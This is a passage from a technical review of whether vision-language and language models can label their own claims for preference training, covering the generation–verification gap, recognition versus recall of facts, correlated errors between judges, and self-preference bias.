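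Llama 3 is an open language model from Meta. The two versions report identical results for the self-labeled LLaVA model on all eight shared scores, which suggests that both describe the same training run. If so, at least one version is wrong about how the data was produced.

The scores come from the labeler under either account, so the disagreement matters less for the judgment of truth than it might seem. Llama 3 receives only text here, so it can't give the reference model information about what the clock shows. It may well have learned from text that the Elizabeth Tower is Gothic, but it is instructed to extract and rephrase claims, not to correct them.

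Outside help in determining what is true would be different, and a method with "self" in its name can include it. Chen and colleagues present their training method as self-calibration, and the model does judge its own sentences. But the method also compares each complete description with the dataset's human-labeled list of objects in the picture. If the description mentions an object that isn't on the list, the part of the reward for the complete description is zero.

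Even when OmniLMM labels its own answers, RLAIF-V relies on Llama 3 to split them into claims and turn the claims into questions. The labeler never scores a claim that the splitting step missed, and a garbled question gets a meaningless score. Both tasks require skill with language, and a small vision-language model may not have enough of it. Yu and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 produce 2,000 examples of the two tasks, then used them to train the 8-billion-parameter version. They did this for efficiency, but it also suggests that they didn't expect a model of that size to do the work well enough without extra training.

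The later version of the TPR paper also applies self-labeling to Qwen-VL-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. If its account of the side work is correct, this small model split the descriptions, wrote the questions, and sorted and judged the claims. If Llama 3 did the side work, the experiments support only the narrower claim that a small vision-language model can usefully judge its own claims once a capable language model has laid them out one by one. Until the discrepancy is resolved, the narrower claim is safer.

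## Why might a model recognise as false a claim that it would itself write?

When a model labels its own claims, it can recognise a false one even though the same parameters produce both the claim and the judgment. For example, LLaVA-1.5 could describe a clock that wasn't in the picture and then correctly deny that there was one.

A model may recognise a false claim that it would itself write partly because writing and judging use its probabilities differently. To write a time, the model has to pick one, and it often picks something other than its most likely answer. If it gives the correct time, 10:35, four times out of ten and spreads the rest over various wrong times, it will usually write a wrong time, even though 10:35 is its most common answer. When the model judges a time it has been given, it only has to answer yes or no.

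Judging a claim can also be easier than writing it. Checking a completed sudoku takes less work than solving one, and people often recognize a name that they couldn't have recalled. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) calls the first advantage computational and the second factual, and a model may have one without the other.

### Measuring what a labeler adds

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the benefit of judging with a quantity they call the generation–verification gap:

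$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Here *f* is the model that writes the answers and *g* is the labeler. With self-labeling they are the same model. *J* is the average quality of the answers, which for right-or-wrong questions is the share that are right. The labeler gives each answer a score *u<sub>g</sub>*, and *w* turns the score into a weight, for example 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. The expression *f*[*w*(*u<sub>g</sub>*)] is the writer after filtering, with each answer's probability multiplied by its weight and the results rescaled to add up to 1. The gap is therefore the accuracy of the answers that pass the filter minus the accuracy of all the answers. The weight can also be the exponential factor in the formula for DPO's ideal outcome, so the definition covers preference training as well as simple filtering.

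Suppose a model writes ten answers to a question and four are right. The labeler accepts three of the four right answers and two of the six wrong ones. Three of the five accepted answers are right, so accuracy rises from 40% to 60% and the gap is 20 percentage points. If the labeler instead accepts half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, two of the five accepted answers are right, so accuracy stays at 40% and the gap is zero.

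Song and colleagues also compute a relative gap, which is the gain divided by the room for improvement. In the first example, the model gained 20 of a possible 60 points, so the relative gap is one third.

For a labeler that simply accepts or rejects, the gap on a single question works out to

$$\text{gap} = \frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

where *p* is the share of the written answers that are right, *a* is the share of right answers that the labeler accepts, and *b* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If *a* equals *b*, the labeler can't tell right from wrong and the gap is zero. If *b* is larger, filtering makes things worse. But the gap is also zero when *p* is 0 or 1, however good the labeler is, because answers that are all wrong or all right leave it nothing to choose between.

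### Math, sudoku and trivia

Song and colleagues tested base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. One judging method compares the probabilities of the words "Correct" and "Incorrect", which ranks answers in nearly the same way as He and colleagues' yes-or-no score. In other methods, the model reasons in writing before giving a verdict or a grade, or compares answers in a knockout tournament.

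On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, most models gained a few points. When Qwen-2 7B kept only the fifth of its answers with the highest probability of "Correct", its accuracy rose from 76.4% to about 81%. Results for small models were mixed, although Song and colleagues conclude that such models cannot improve by judging themselves. With the same filter, the smallest Qwen-1.5 model, with half a billion parameters, lost 1.4 points, but Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, which they also list as failures, gained 3.4 and 2.2 points. Both gained less than one point when they had to reason in writing first, so a small model may judge better without that step. The probability method was erratic, though, and lowered the accuracy of the much larger Qwen-1.5 14B by 5.6 points.

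The relative gap tended to grow with the computation used in initial training, at least when the model reasoned before grading. In the Qwen-1.5 family, it rose from about zero for the smallest model to 15% for the largest (72 billion parameters).

Sudoku shows that a task can be easy to check in principle but hard for a given model to check. Checking a solution to the four-by-four puzzles only requires looking for repeated or altered numbers. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 base model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 points, but the three smaller Qwen-2 base models gained essentially nothing.

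The results were even worse on trivia. Song and colleagues gave 21 models 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions with short answers. The models' accuracy ranged from 6% to 46%, so all of them had plenty of room to improve. Yet none gained as much as one percentage point, and several lost accuracy. Song and colleagues suggest that this is because answering a trivia question and checking an answer both depend on whether the model has learned the fact.

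This result should be treated with some care because the trivia tests used only the probability method, which was erratic on math. An answer also counted as right only if it appeared on a list, so a labeler that accepted a correct answer in unlisted wording would have looked mistaken. Still, these problems are unlikely to have hidden a large gap in all 21 models.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) presents its results as confirmation, but they support the trivia finding less strongly than they first appear to. Across 37 models and nine sets of questions, it found larger gains from judging in math and logic than in tasks that depend on knowledge. However, its knowledge questions are multiple-choice, so the model already sees the right answer among the options. Answering such a question already involves recognising the right answer, which leaves less for a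 labeler to add.

### A stronger judge or a weaker writer

Song and colleagues also had models judge each other's answers, within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. The gap grew with a more capable labeler for the same writer, but shrank with a more capable writer for the same labeler, because the writer's remaining errors were harder to detect. Having a smaller model judge a larger one did not reliably help. Both trends favor the larger labeler that He and colleagues used.

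*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also found that errors are harder to detect when a stronger model writes them, in tests of 15 models on knowledge questions as well as math. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong math answers that Llama-3.1-8B wrote, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. One reason is that weak models more often make obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves within a solution.

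That part of the advantage probably doesn't apply to He and colleagues' method. "The clock shows 6:20" is too short to contradict itself, so a labeler has to know or see something about the clock to reject it. A more capable labeler doesn't always have that information. On the hardest knowledge questions, Zhou and colleagues found that more capable labelers were hardly any more accurate than weak ones.

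Lu and colleagues found that a labeler from a different model family usually helped more than the writer or another model from its family. Recent reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging themselves, which seems to conflict with the growing relative gap that Song and colleagues found. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If this is right, self-labeling helps most with models like LLaVA-1.5, which write their descriptions without checking them along the way.

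### Facts that a model has partly learned

It is nearly impossible to find out how often a real fact appeared in a model's training data, so Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and wrote ten differently worded sentences for each. They trained two models from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2) on these sentences, one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion.

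The training text contained only statements. After each pass through it, the researchers tested whether the models could supply the missing answer, accept the true answer and reject a false one. Accepting and rejecting counted equally, so a model that always accepted would score 50%.

All eight models learned to recognise facts before they could produce them. At one stage, a model could judge statements about a fact well above chance but almost never supply the answer itself. More training usually closed this gap, although it never fully closed in the smaller Phi-4 model. The gap could not be detected from the training loss, which could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed. Davidson and colleagues suggest that recognition is easier because it only requires choosing between two words, whereas a name has to be produced piece by piece, with a chance of error at each step.

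Recognition also lasted longer than recall. The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' accuracy at supplying the invented answers collapsed, while their accuracy at recognizing them fell more slowly and leveled off at a higher point. Recognition declined least in the larger models and in those trained on the invented facts for longer. A model may therefore still recognize a fact that it can no longer state.

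The third finding is less encouraging for self-labeling. Davidson and colleagues rewrote the sentences with a new answer to each question and continued training. The models switched to producing the new answer, but they accepted both the new one and the old one as correct. The new sentences had included no statement that the old answer was now wrong. The verdicts of such a labeler can't be used to choose between the two answers. Its probabilities might still favor the newer one, but the experiment recorded only verdicts.

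The recognition test was also fairly easy. The false statements described in the paper's appendix pair an invented name with a real one, as in the claim that Hoibalbali cures malaria. A model can reject that claim because of what it already knows about malaria. A self-labeling model has to choose between rival answers to the same question, and the experiment with updated facts suggests that this is harder.

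### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues conclude that a model learns a fact in three stages as it sees the fact more often. With too little exposure, it can neither recognize nor produce the answer. With more, it can recognize the answer but not yet produce it. With enough, it can do both.

To see whether commercial models show the same pattern, they used facts from 2002 to 2024 that had received different amounts of coverage: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery. They made false versions by changing the index by up to 2%, the score by one to ten points, or two of the five main lottery numbers. The more widely covered the facts, the earlier the year from which models could both recognize and produce them. Models could not do both for lottery numbers from any year.

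NBA games from around 2013 fall in the middle. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the right score for about 50% of them, but it accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected an altered one 88% of the time. Davidson and colleagues calculate that if the model judged one true and one false score for the same game, it would accept only the true one in 70% of cases, only the false one in 2.4%, and both or neither in the rest. If these verdicts were used to label preference pairs, about 97% of the pairs in which the model accepted only one score would have the right label. However, the calculation assumes that the two verdicts are independent, and the false scores were made by randomly changing the true ones, not taken from the model's own guesses.

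The averages over the three kinds of fact, with the models set to low reasoning effort, are less impressive:

| Model | Produces the answer | Accepts a true answer | Rejects a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% |

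Davidson and colleagues average the last two columns, subtract the first and report that the difference is widest in the smallest models. This difference is a misleading measure of whether a model can serve as a labeler. GPT 5.4 Nano has the widest, 39 points, but its judgments are worse than chance. It accepted 71% of the false answers and only 49% of the true ones. Its difference is large because it produced no right answers, partly because it often declined to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro judges 33 points better than the 50% that guessing would give, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 17 points better. The smaller models in each family are the worse judges, as in Song and colleagues' results on math.

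More reasoning did not clearly help. Raising the effort from low to medium left production almost unchanged, and it made GPT 5.4 Mini accept more true answers (from 71% to 91%) but also more false ones (from 46% to 57%). A labeler from another company was not fully independent. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false basketball score in 17% of cases, more than twice the rate expected if their errors were unrelated.

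The researchers also used the weekly Billboard chart of popular songs to look for outdated facts in these models. For both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, the odds of rejecting a wrong song were roughly 40% lower if the song had held the same rank in a nearby week than if it was a random song from the top ten. This resembles the acceptance of old answers about the invented facts. However, a song that was third last week may well be fourth this week, so the models may have accepted it only because its rank was nearly right.

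### Why the two papers disagree about facts

Song and colleagues found almost no gap on trivia, while Davidson and colleagues found a clear one on facts. *The Future of Facts* attributes the difference to the models in Song's study having seen the trivia so often that they could both recognize and produce the answers. That explanation fits badly with those models' accuracies, which ranged from 6% to 46%.

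The explanation could work in a modified form if a model with 41% accuracy answered about 41% of the questions correctly every time and never answered the rest correctly. Each question would then have a *p* close to 1 or 0, and filtering would gain almost nothing on any of them. The trivia would consist mostly of facts the models had learned either thoroughly or not at all. Song and colleagues don't report how the right answers were spread over the questions, so this is a guess.

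The two papers also use the same name for different measurements. Davidson and colleagues show the model a true answer and a false one, while Song and colleagues filter only what the model writes. A model that recognizes the right answer but never writes it does well on the first test but gains nothing from filtering. In extreme cases documented in *Inside-Out* (2025), scores computed from a model's internal activity ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones, yet the model never wrote that answer in 1,000 attempts. Davidson and colleagues did not test filtering, so their results don't contradict the earlier finding.

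The older test is more relevant to self-correction because the candidates come from the reference model. Wrong answers are also more relevant when they come from that model, since a random change to a basketball score may be easier to reject than the score the model would have guessed. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues more generally that a labeler can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones its own writer tends to make. The 97% figure for basketball scores is therefore probably too high for self-labeling.

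Facts that a model has stored but can't readily produce seem to be common. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it after reading the text that precedes it in the original article, and as known if the model could also reliably answer four questions about it, two in each direction, without that text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third without reasoning first.

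Models recalled facts less reliably when the question was reversed. A model may be able to say that the band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club, yet be unable to say which band played its first show there. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When the models could choose from four options, the reverse questions were no harder. Models can therefore recognise real facts that they fail to produce, and choosing among options is close to what a labeler does when it ranks candidates.

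Small models, by contrast, often haven't stored the facts at all. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to store 23%. Most of the reference models in the image experiments are between these sizes, so for many obscure facts they would have no stored knowledge to recognise.

Calderon and colleagues also found that, with reasoning, the strongest models recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that more effort didn't help with prices and scores, because Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, whereas Davidson and colleagues compared a medium amount with a small one. A train of thought also seems more likely to lead to the name of a band than to a closing price.

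### Where self-labeling should help

Together, these results suggest that self-labeling should help most with claims that the model half knows, meaning that it writes both right and wrong versions and tends to accept the right ones. The formula for the gap shows how much depends on this. The percentages below are invented:

| What the model has learned | Right answers among those it writes | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy after filtering |
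|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the fact | 5% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Part of it | 40% | 80% | 30% | 64% |
| A false version | 5% | 20% | 90% | 1% |
| The fact, thoroughly | 98% | 95% | 10% | 99.8% |

A model that has learned nothing about a fact accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its labels are noise. A model that has learned a false version of the fact gives worse labels, because it rejects the few right answers it writes. Training on those labels would make the false claim more likely. A model that has learned the fact thoroughly labels answers well but makes few errors to correct.

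The prediction is somewhat different for pictures, because the evidence is in the input and the model doesn't have to remember it. A model that mentions a fork because forks usually accompany knives can look for the fork when it judges the claim. But it still needs the skill to check the claim. To judge a claim about the time shown on a clock, for example, it must be able to read the hands.

A moderately capable labeler should make more claims correctable, since it may recognize things that the reference model doesn't. It improves *a* and *b* in the formula but doesn't affect *p*, because the reference model still writes the candidates. If the reference model never writes the right answer, the stronger labeler can't select it.

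## When does a model fail to tell its own true claims from its false ones?

The labeler may not pick the right answer even when it is among the candidates. A model may be no better at choosing among its answers than at writing them. Reading its own answer may sway its judgment, or the false belief that led it to make a claim may also lead it to approve that claim. It may also favor text that sounds like its own. The evidence for these failures is uneven, and some of it comes from older models.

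### Choosing among its own answers

*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 language models. Each model wrote several answers to each question, then saw all of them and chose the best. The difference between the score of the chosen answer and that of a randomly picked one measures how much choosing improves the score. This difference is close to the generation–verification gap for a filter that keeps a single answer.

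The questions covered grade-school math, trivia, common misconceptions and following instructions. In 54 of 56 tests, choosing brought no statistically reliable gain. The two exceptions were small gains on trivia, by Llama-2 70B (from 53.2% to 56.4%) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (from 67.1% to 69.2%). Choosing lowered the average trivia score by one point, but only because Llama-2 7B fell from 37.1% to 20.2%. Without that model, the average change is slightly positive. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the base version of Llama-3 70B gained a little on every task they were tested on, so choosing probably did help the stronger models slightly, though single tests could not establish this.

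Jiang and colleagues gave some of the models more worked examples, or examples with explanations, but the gains were small or negative. They then made the wrong answers less plausible by replacing a model's wrong trivia answers with right answers to other questions. With this change, models were much better at choosing the right answer than at writing one. The models could evidently follow the instruction to choose, but had struggled because their own wrong answers were plausible.

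Two models did better without such help. Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2 learned partly by filling gaps in text, whereas most language models learn only by predicting the next word. Choosing raised their scores by 4 to 6 points on questions about trivia and misconceptions. Jiang and colleagues suspect that next-word training favors writing over judging, but note that the two models also had different training data.

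Picking the single best answer is harder than what preference training requires, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. A preference pair only needs its two answers in the right order, and He and colleagues' method takes them from the top and bottom of the ranking. A labeler that can only spot the worst candidate is therefore still useful. Suppose a model has written four different clock times, and in 80% of cases one of them is right. A random pick is then right 20% of the time. If the labeler's top-ranked time is also right 20% of the time, it is no better than a random pick. But if its bottom-ranked time is right only 5% of the time, then among pairs that contain the right time, the label is correct in 20 cases out of 25.

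More recent models may also be better judges of their own work. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write from the perspective of a given time and place between 1831 and 1930. One question asks what a theosophical magazine of 1903 would have said about the soul after death. The researchers then had each model choose between a genuine text from the period and one of its own answers that had earned less than half credit. All the reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, chose the genuine text in 71% to 84% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

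Underwood and colleagues note that this conflicts with findings from 2024. They suggest that imitating the past may be unusually easy to criticize and hard to do, or that reasoning models may have changed the balance between writing and judging.

The test was easier than self-labeling. One option was always genuine, whereas a labeler often has to choose between two false claims. The genuine text also had a different author, which its style could reveal. In an informal trial, Claude Opus 5 identified a machine-written sentence about sleeves, supposedly from an 1870s women's magazine, because it named no fabric or type of sleeve. A labeler has no such clue when the reference model writes both candidates. In addition, a Claude model had already used period texts to mark down the poor answers, so their flaws were probably of a kind that language models can detect.

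There is also evidence that reasoning training makes models worse at judging their own answers. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after this training. It improved the models' answers, by 35 percentage points on average for Qwen3, but the trained models accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from filtering their answers. They also became better at judging models from other families. The two results can both be true, because a reasoning model may recognize a genuine text next to its own poor imitation, yet approve its own mistake when it has nothing better to compare it with. Ranking two candidate answers falls between these cases, because the model can compare them, but neither is guaranteed to be right.

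### Reading the answer before judging it

A vision-language model can miss its own errors when it checks a picture with its own description in the input, much as people proofreading their own text tend to see what they meant to write. If the description wrongly mentions a boat, the model may interpret the picture as containing one and approve the claim.

*Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a false claim arises. A photograph shows a wakeboarder holding a tow rope, with no boat in view. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model that accepts pictures, sound and video, described the rope as attached to a boat. When it had to list separate facts, it connected the rope to an unseen source. Across a set of such pictures, the model mentioned the expected but absent object about 2.6 times less often when listing facts than when describing the picture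 freely. Zhao and colleagues think this is because each word in a free description builds on the words before it, so early claims lead the model to mention things that usually accompany them.

They then tested three ways for a model to revise its descriptions without training. In the simplest, the model reads the picture and its description together, writes a critique and revises, for up to five rounds. In the second, it lists the facts in the picture without seeing the description, lists the claims in the description separately, and uses both lists to write its critique. The full method, called TIGER, replaces the critique with a fixed formula that scores each claim by how poorly the facts from the picture support it and how strongly they conflict with it. The model then revises the highest-scoring fifth of the claims.

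The table shows the share of descriptions with an invented object, using pictures from COCO:

| Model | No revision | Critique with description in view | Separate lists | Separate lists and risk ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 7.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.0% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0% | 10.5% | 5.1% | 5.0% |

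The simple critique increased hallucinations in Qwen2.5-Omni and Claude Haiku 4.5, made no difference to GPT-5.5 and helped Gemini 3.5 Flash. The increase in Qwen2.5-Omni was small, given that its rate without revision varied by about 0.8 points between runs. The drop in its descriptions' similarity to human captions, from 0.588 before revision to 0.528 after, is clearer evidence of harm. Separating the lists undid the harm in both Qwen2.5-Omni and Claude Haiku. It accounts for nearly all of the improvement in Claude Haiku, while most or all of the improvement in Qwen2.5-Omni and GPT-5.5 came from the ranking.

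To test their explanation, Zhao and colleagues chose 1,000 pictures that each showed one thing without the object that usually appears with it, such as a kitchen without a knife. The feedback to Qwen2.5-Omni mentioned the missing object for 5.0% of the pictures with the simple critique, 4.0% with separate lists and 2.0% with the full method. This supports the explanation only weakly. With 1,000 pictures, the difference between 5.0% and 4.0% could be chance. The count also includes every mention, so correct feedback to delete the knife would count as a failure. And the full method passes on only the riskiest claims, so its feedback has fewer chances to mention any object.

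The method from He and colleagues already avoids much of this problem because its labeler sees each claim without the surrounding description. Leaving out the description also gave slightly better judgments in Wang and Lai's tests. The yes-or-no question has to name the claim, which could still sway the labeler, but it names every rival claim in the same way.

Zhao and colleagues also provide some support for self-labeling. In their method, the same model writes the description and lists the facts used to check it. With the model's own list, 5.0% of the revised descriptions contained an invented object, against 5.5% when Grounding DINO, a separate object detector, supplied the facts. So for common objects, the model's list was no worse a standard than the detector's. The method also tolerated random noise in the list. Deleting 30% of the facts raised the rate only to 5.4%, and adding as many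 facts from other pictures raised it to 5.3%. However, random noise is easier to tolerate than a mistake the model makes every time.

### The same mistake twice

Suppose a model confuses the hour and minute hands of a clock, so it reads 10:35 as about 6:53. It writes 6:53 in its description, gives 6:53 when asked directly, and answers yes to "Is the time 6:53?". If the same model is the labeler, hiding the description from it doesn't help, because it misreads the picture the same way again. This is a *systematic error*, one that recurs in the same direction, so asking the model again doesn't reveal it.

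Using a different model as the labeler works only if that model makes different mistakes, which is less common than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

On one collection, with 71 models, pairs agreed in 60% of these cases, while random choices among the wrong options would agree in a third. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, pairs agreed in 42% of cases, compared with 12.7% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for company and design.

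Not all of this agreement reflects shared false beliefs. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict. Some answer keys are also wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and in some cases where nearly every model chose the same "wrong" answer, the test was at fault.

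Kim and colleagues also tested a strong model as a judge, using its answers as the answer key for other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted their mistakes whenever it had made the same ones. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. Such a judge would give itself a perfect score. Similarly, a moderately capable labeler is more accurate than the reference model but can't catch the mistakes they share.

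Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how much the overlap matters. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be the shares of false claims that two models accept, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. The share of false claims that both accept is

$$\text{FA} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

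The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the additional overlap from related errors. For example, suppose the reference model accepts 30% of false claims. The acceptance rates below are invented, but 0.36 and 0.26 are average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured within and across model families:

| Second judge | False claims it accepts | Correlation | False claims both accept |
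|---|---|---|---|
| A model with unrelated errors | 20% | 0 | 6.0% |
| A model from another family | 20% | 0.26 | 10.8% |
| A model from the same family | 20% | 0.36 | 12.6% |
| A more accurate model from the same family | 10% | 0.36 | 7.9% |
| The reference model again | 30% | 1 | 30% |

Asking the same model twice catches no additional errors if it gives the same verdict both times. Using any other model as the second judge helps, but in this example, halving that judge's error rate helps more than switching to a different model family.

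Measurements by Gorbett and colleagues support this. They tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five sets of text-only claims. They judged truth both from the models' answers and from simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, switching from a partner in the same family to one in another lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer would learn more from testing a particular pair than from knowing which families the models belong to.

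Reading a model's internal activity instead of its answers lowered the share from 13.3% to 9.1%. The drop also came from better accuracy, since the errors were at least as correlated as before.

This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that labelers from other families help more, perhaps because the models in the two studies judged different kinds of text. Gorbett and colleagues gave both models the same ready-made claims, and they warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that the other wrote. Lu and colleagues tested that case and found that the more a labeler's own solutions resembled the writer's, the more of the writer's wrong answers it accepted. Their setting is closer to self-correction, so using a labeler from another family may help more there than we would expect from Gorbett and colleagues' results. Neither study included pictures, where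 the part of the model that processes the image can add further shared errors.

Adding more judges soon stops helping. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models. A standard formula converts *k* judges with average correlation φ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

By this measure, the nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Two such judges would be equivalent to 1.4, and an unlimited number to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

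Contradictions can reveal some of a labeler's errors even when no one knows the truth. If a labeler accepts both 10:35 and 10:30 as the time on the same clock, at least one answer must be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues used pairs of opposite claims to find cases in which two models both contradicted themselves in this way. After they corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes", these contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted, depending on the data. The labeler used by He and colleagues could run a similar check using the scores it already gives to individual rival claims.

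The check can't detect a consistent mistake. A labeler that misreads a clock, accepting 6:53 and rejecting 10:35, looks the same as one that reads it correctly. When two models both accepted a claim, it was typically false 8% to 37% of the time on the three harder datasets, but less than 3% of the time on simple factual statements. Agreement between a reference model and its labeler is therefore good evidence that an easy claim is true, but much weaker evidence for a hard one.

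### Favoring its own text

Many studies have found that models rate their own answers above those of other models. However, *UDA* (2025) reports comparisons on one set of prompts in which this bias ranged from −38% to +90%, so some judges underrated their own answers.

A model can also rate its own answer highly because the answer is good. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers to separate deserved preference from bias. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, but much of that preference was due to their answers being better. Harmful bias, where a judge prefers its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on questions the judge answered badly.

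A judge may approve its own wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, rather than because it favors its own work. In that case, it may also approve another model's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by comparing how a judge votes on its own answers with how it votes on another model's. Only 51% of the examples from earlier findings remained statistically significant, but they made up 89.6% of the total measured self-preference, so the examples that lost significance were mostly the weaker ones.

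When the reference model has written all the candidates, a simple preference for its own work doesn't change their order, just as a constant lean towards "yes" wouldn't. That preference could matter if the labeler compared the model's claims with another source's. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examines the influence of response style and the data used in later training, which should also be much the same for all of one model's candidates.

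A preference for familiar text is different, because some of a model's own claims are more familiar to it than others. According to *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), judges tend to give higher scores to text that closely matches what they would write, in effect treating probable text as good text. If this also holds for short claims, the log odds of "yes" for candidate *i* might look like this:

$$z_i = e_i + b + c\,\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

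Here *e<sub>i</sub>* is the support that the labeler finds in the picture, *b* is a bonus for the model's own text, and *c* is the weight on familiarity, which is measured by the probability the reference model assigns to the claim. The bonus cancels in a comparison, but the familiarity term doesn't.

Suppose the picture favors 10:35, the true time, over 6:20 by odds of three to one, but the model is five times as likely to write 6:20. The labeler ranks 10:35 higher only if 5<sup>*c*</sup> is less than 3, so *c* must be below about 0.68. Above that, the labeler ranks 6:20 higher, and training makes the mistake more frequent. When the model's most frequent answer is right, the same bias improves the labels.

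It remains unclear how large *c* is for short claims about pictures. The studies of self-preference mostly compare a model's answers with those of other models, which mixes *b* and *c*. Nothing would bias a labeler from another model family toward the reference model's style, but it may well share that model's expectations, such as that a fork lies next to a knife. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced the harmful bias, which suggests another remedy. The labeler used by He and colleagues can't benefit from this in its present form, because its score comes from an immediate reply.

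## How well do the two kinds of labeler do when a model is trained on their labels?

Despite these weaknesses, a model can improve a great deal by training on its own labels. The most direct evidence comes from He and colleagues, who trained LLaVA-1.5-7B once on pairs it had labeled itself and once on pairs LLaVA-NeXT-34B had labeled. The first four tests in the table measure hallucination, and the last, LLaVA-Bench, measures general ability in conversation, detailed description and reasoning. The RefoMB scores appear only in the later version of the paper.

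| Test | Before training | Self-labeling | Labeling by the 34B model | Share of the 34B model's gain that self-labeling kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench: answers with an invented object | 53.6% | 5.8% | 4.0% | 96% |
| MMHal-Bench: answers with a hallucination | 51.0% | 44.8% | 31.2% | 31% |
| AMBER: accuracy | 73.5% | 81.7% | 82.3% | 93% |
| RefoMB: trustworthiness win rate | 30.8% | 53.5% | 58.1% | 83% |
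| LLaVA-Bench: overall score | 59.7 | 73.7 | 69.2 | more than all of it |

The last column shows the reduction from self-labeling as a percentage of the reduction from the larger labeler. On Object HalBench, for example, self-labeling lowered the rate by 47.8 points and the larger labeler lowered it by 49.6, which gives 96%.

On three of the four hallucination tests, the two labelers are hard to tell apart. Researchers usually run Object HalBench on 300 to 500 pictures, so the difference between 4.0% and 5.8% is between five and nine descriptions, even though the second rate is nearly 50% higher. On the 99-instruction subset of RefoMB, the gap would be four or five comparisons. He and colleagues report one result per labeler, without repeated runs to show how much such scores vary by chance.

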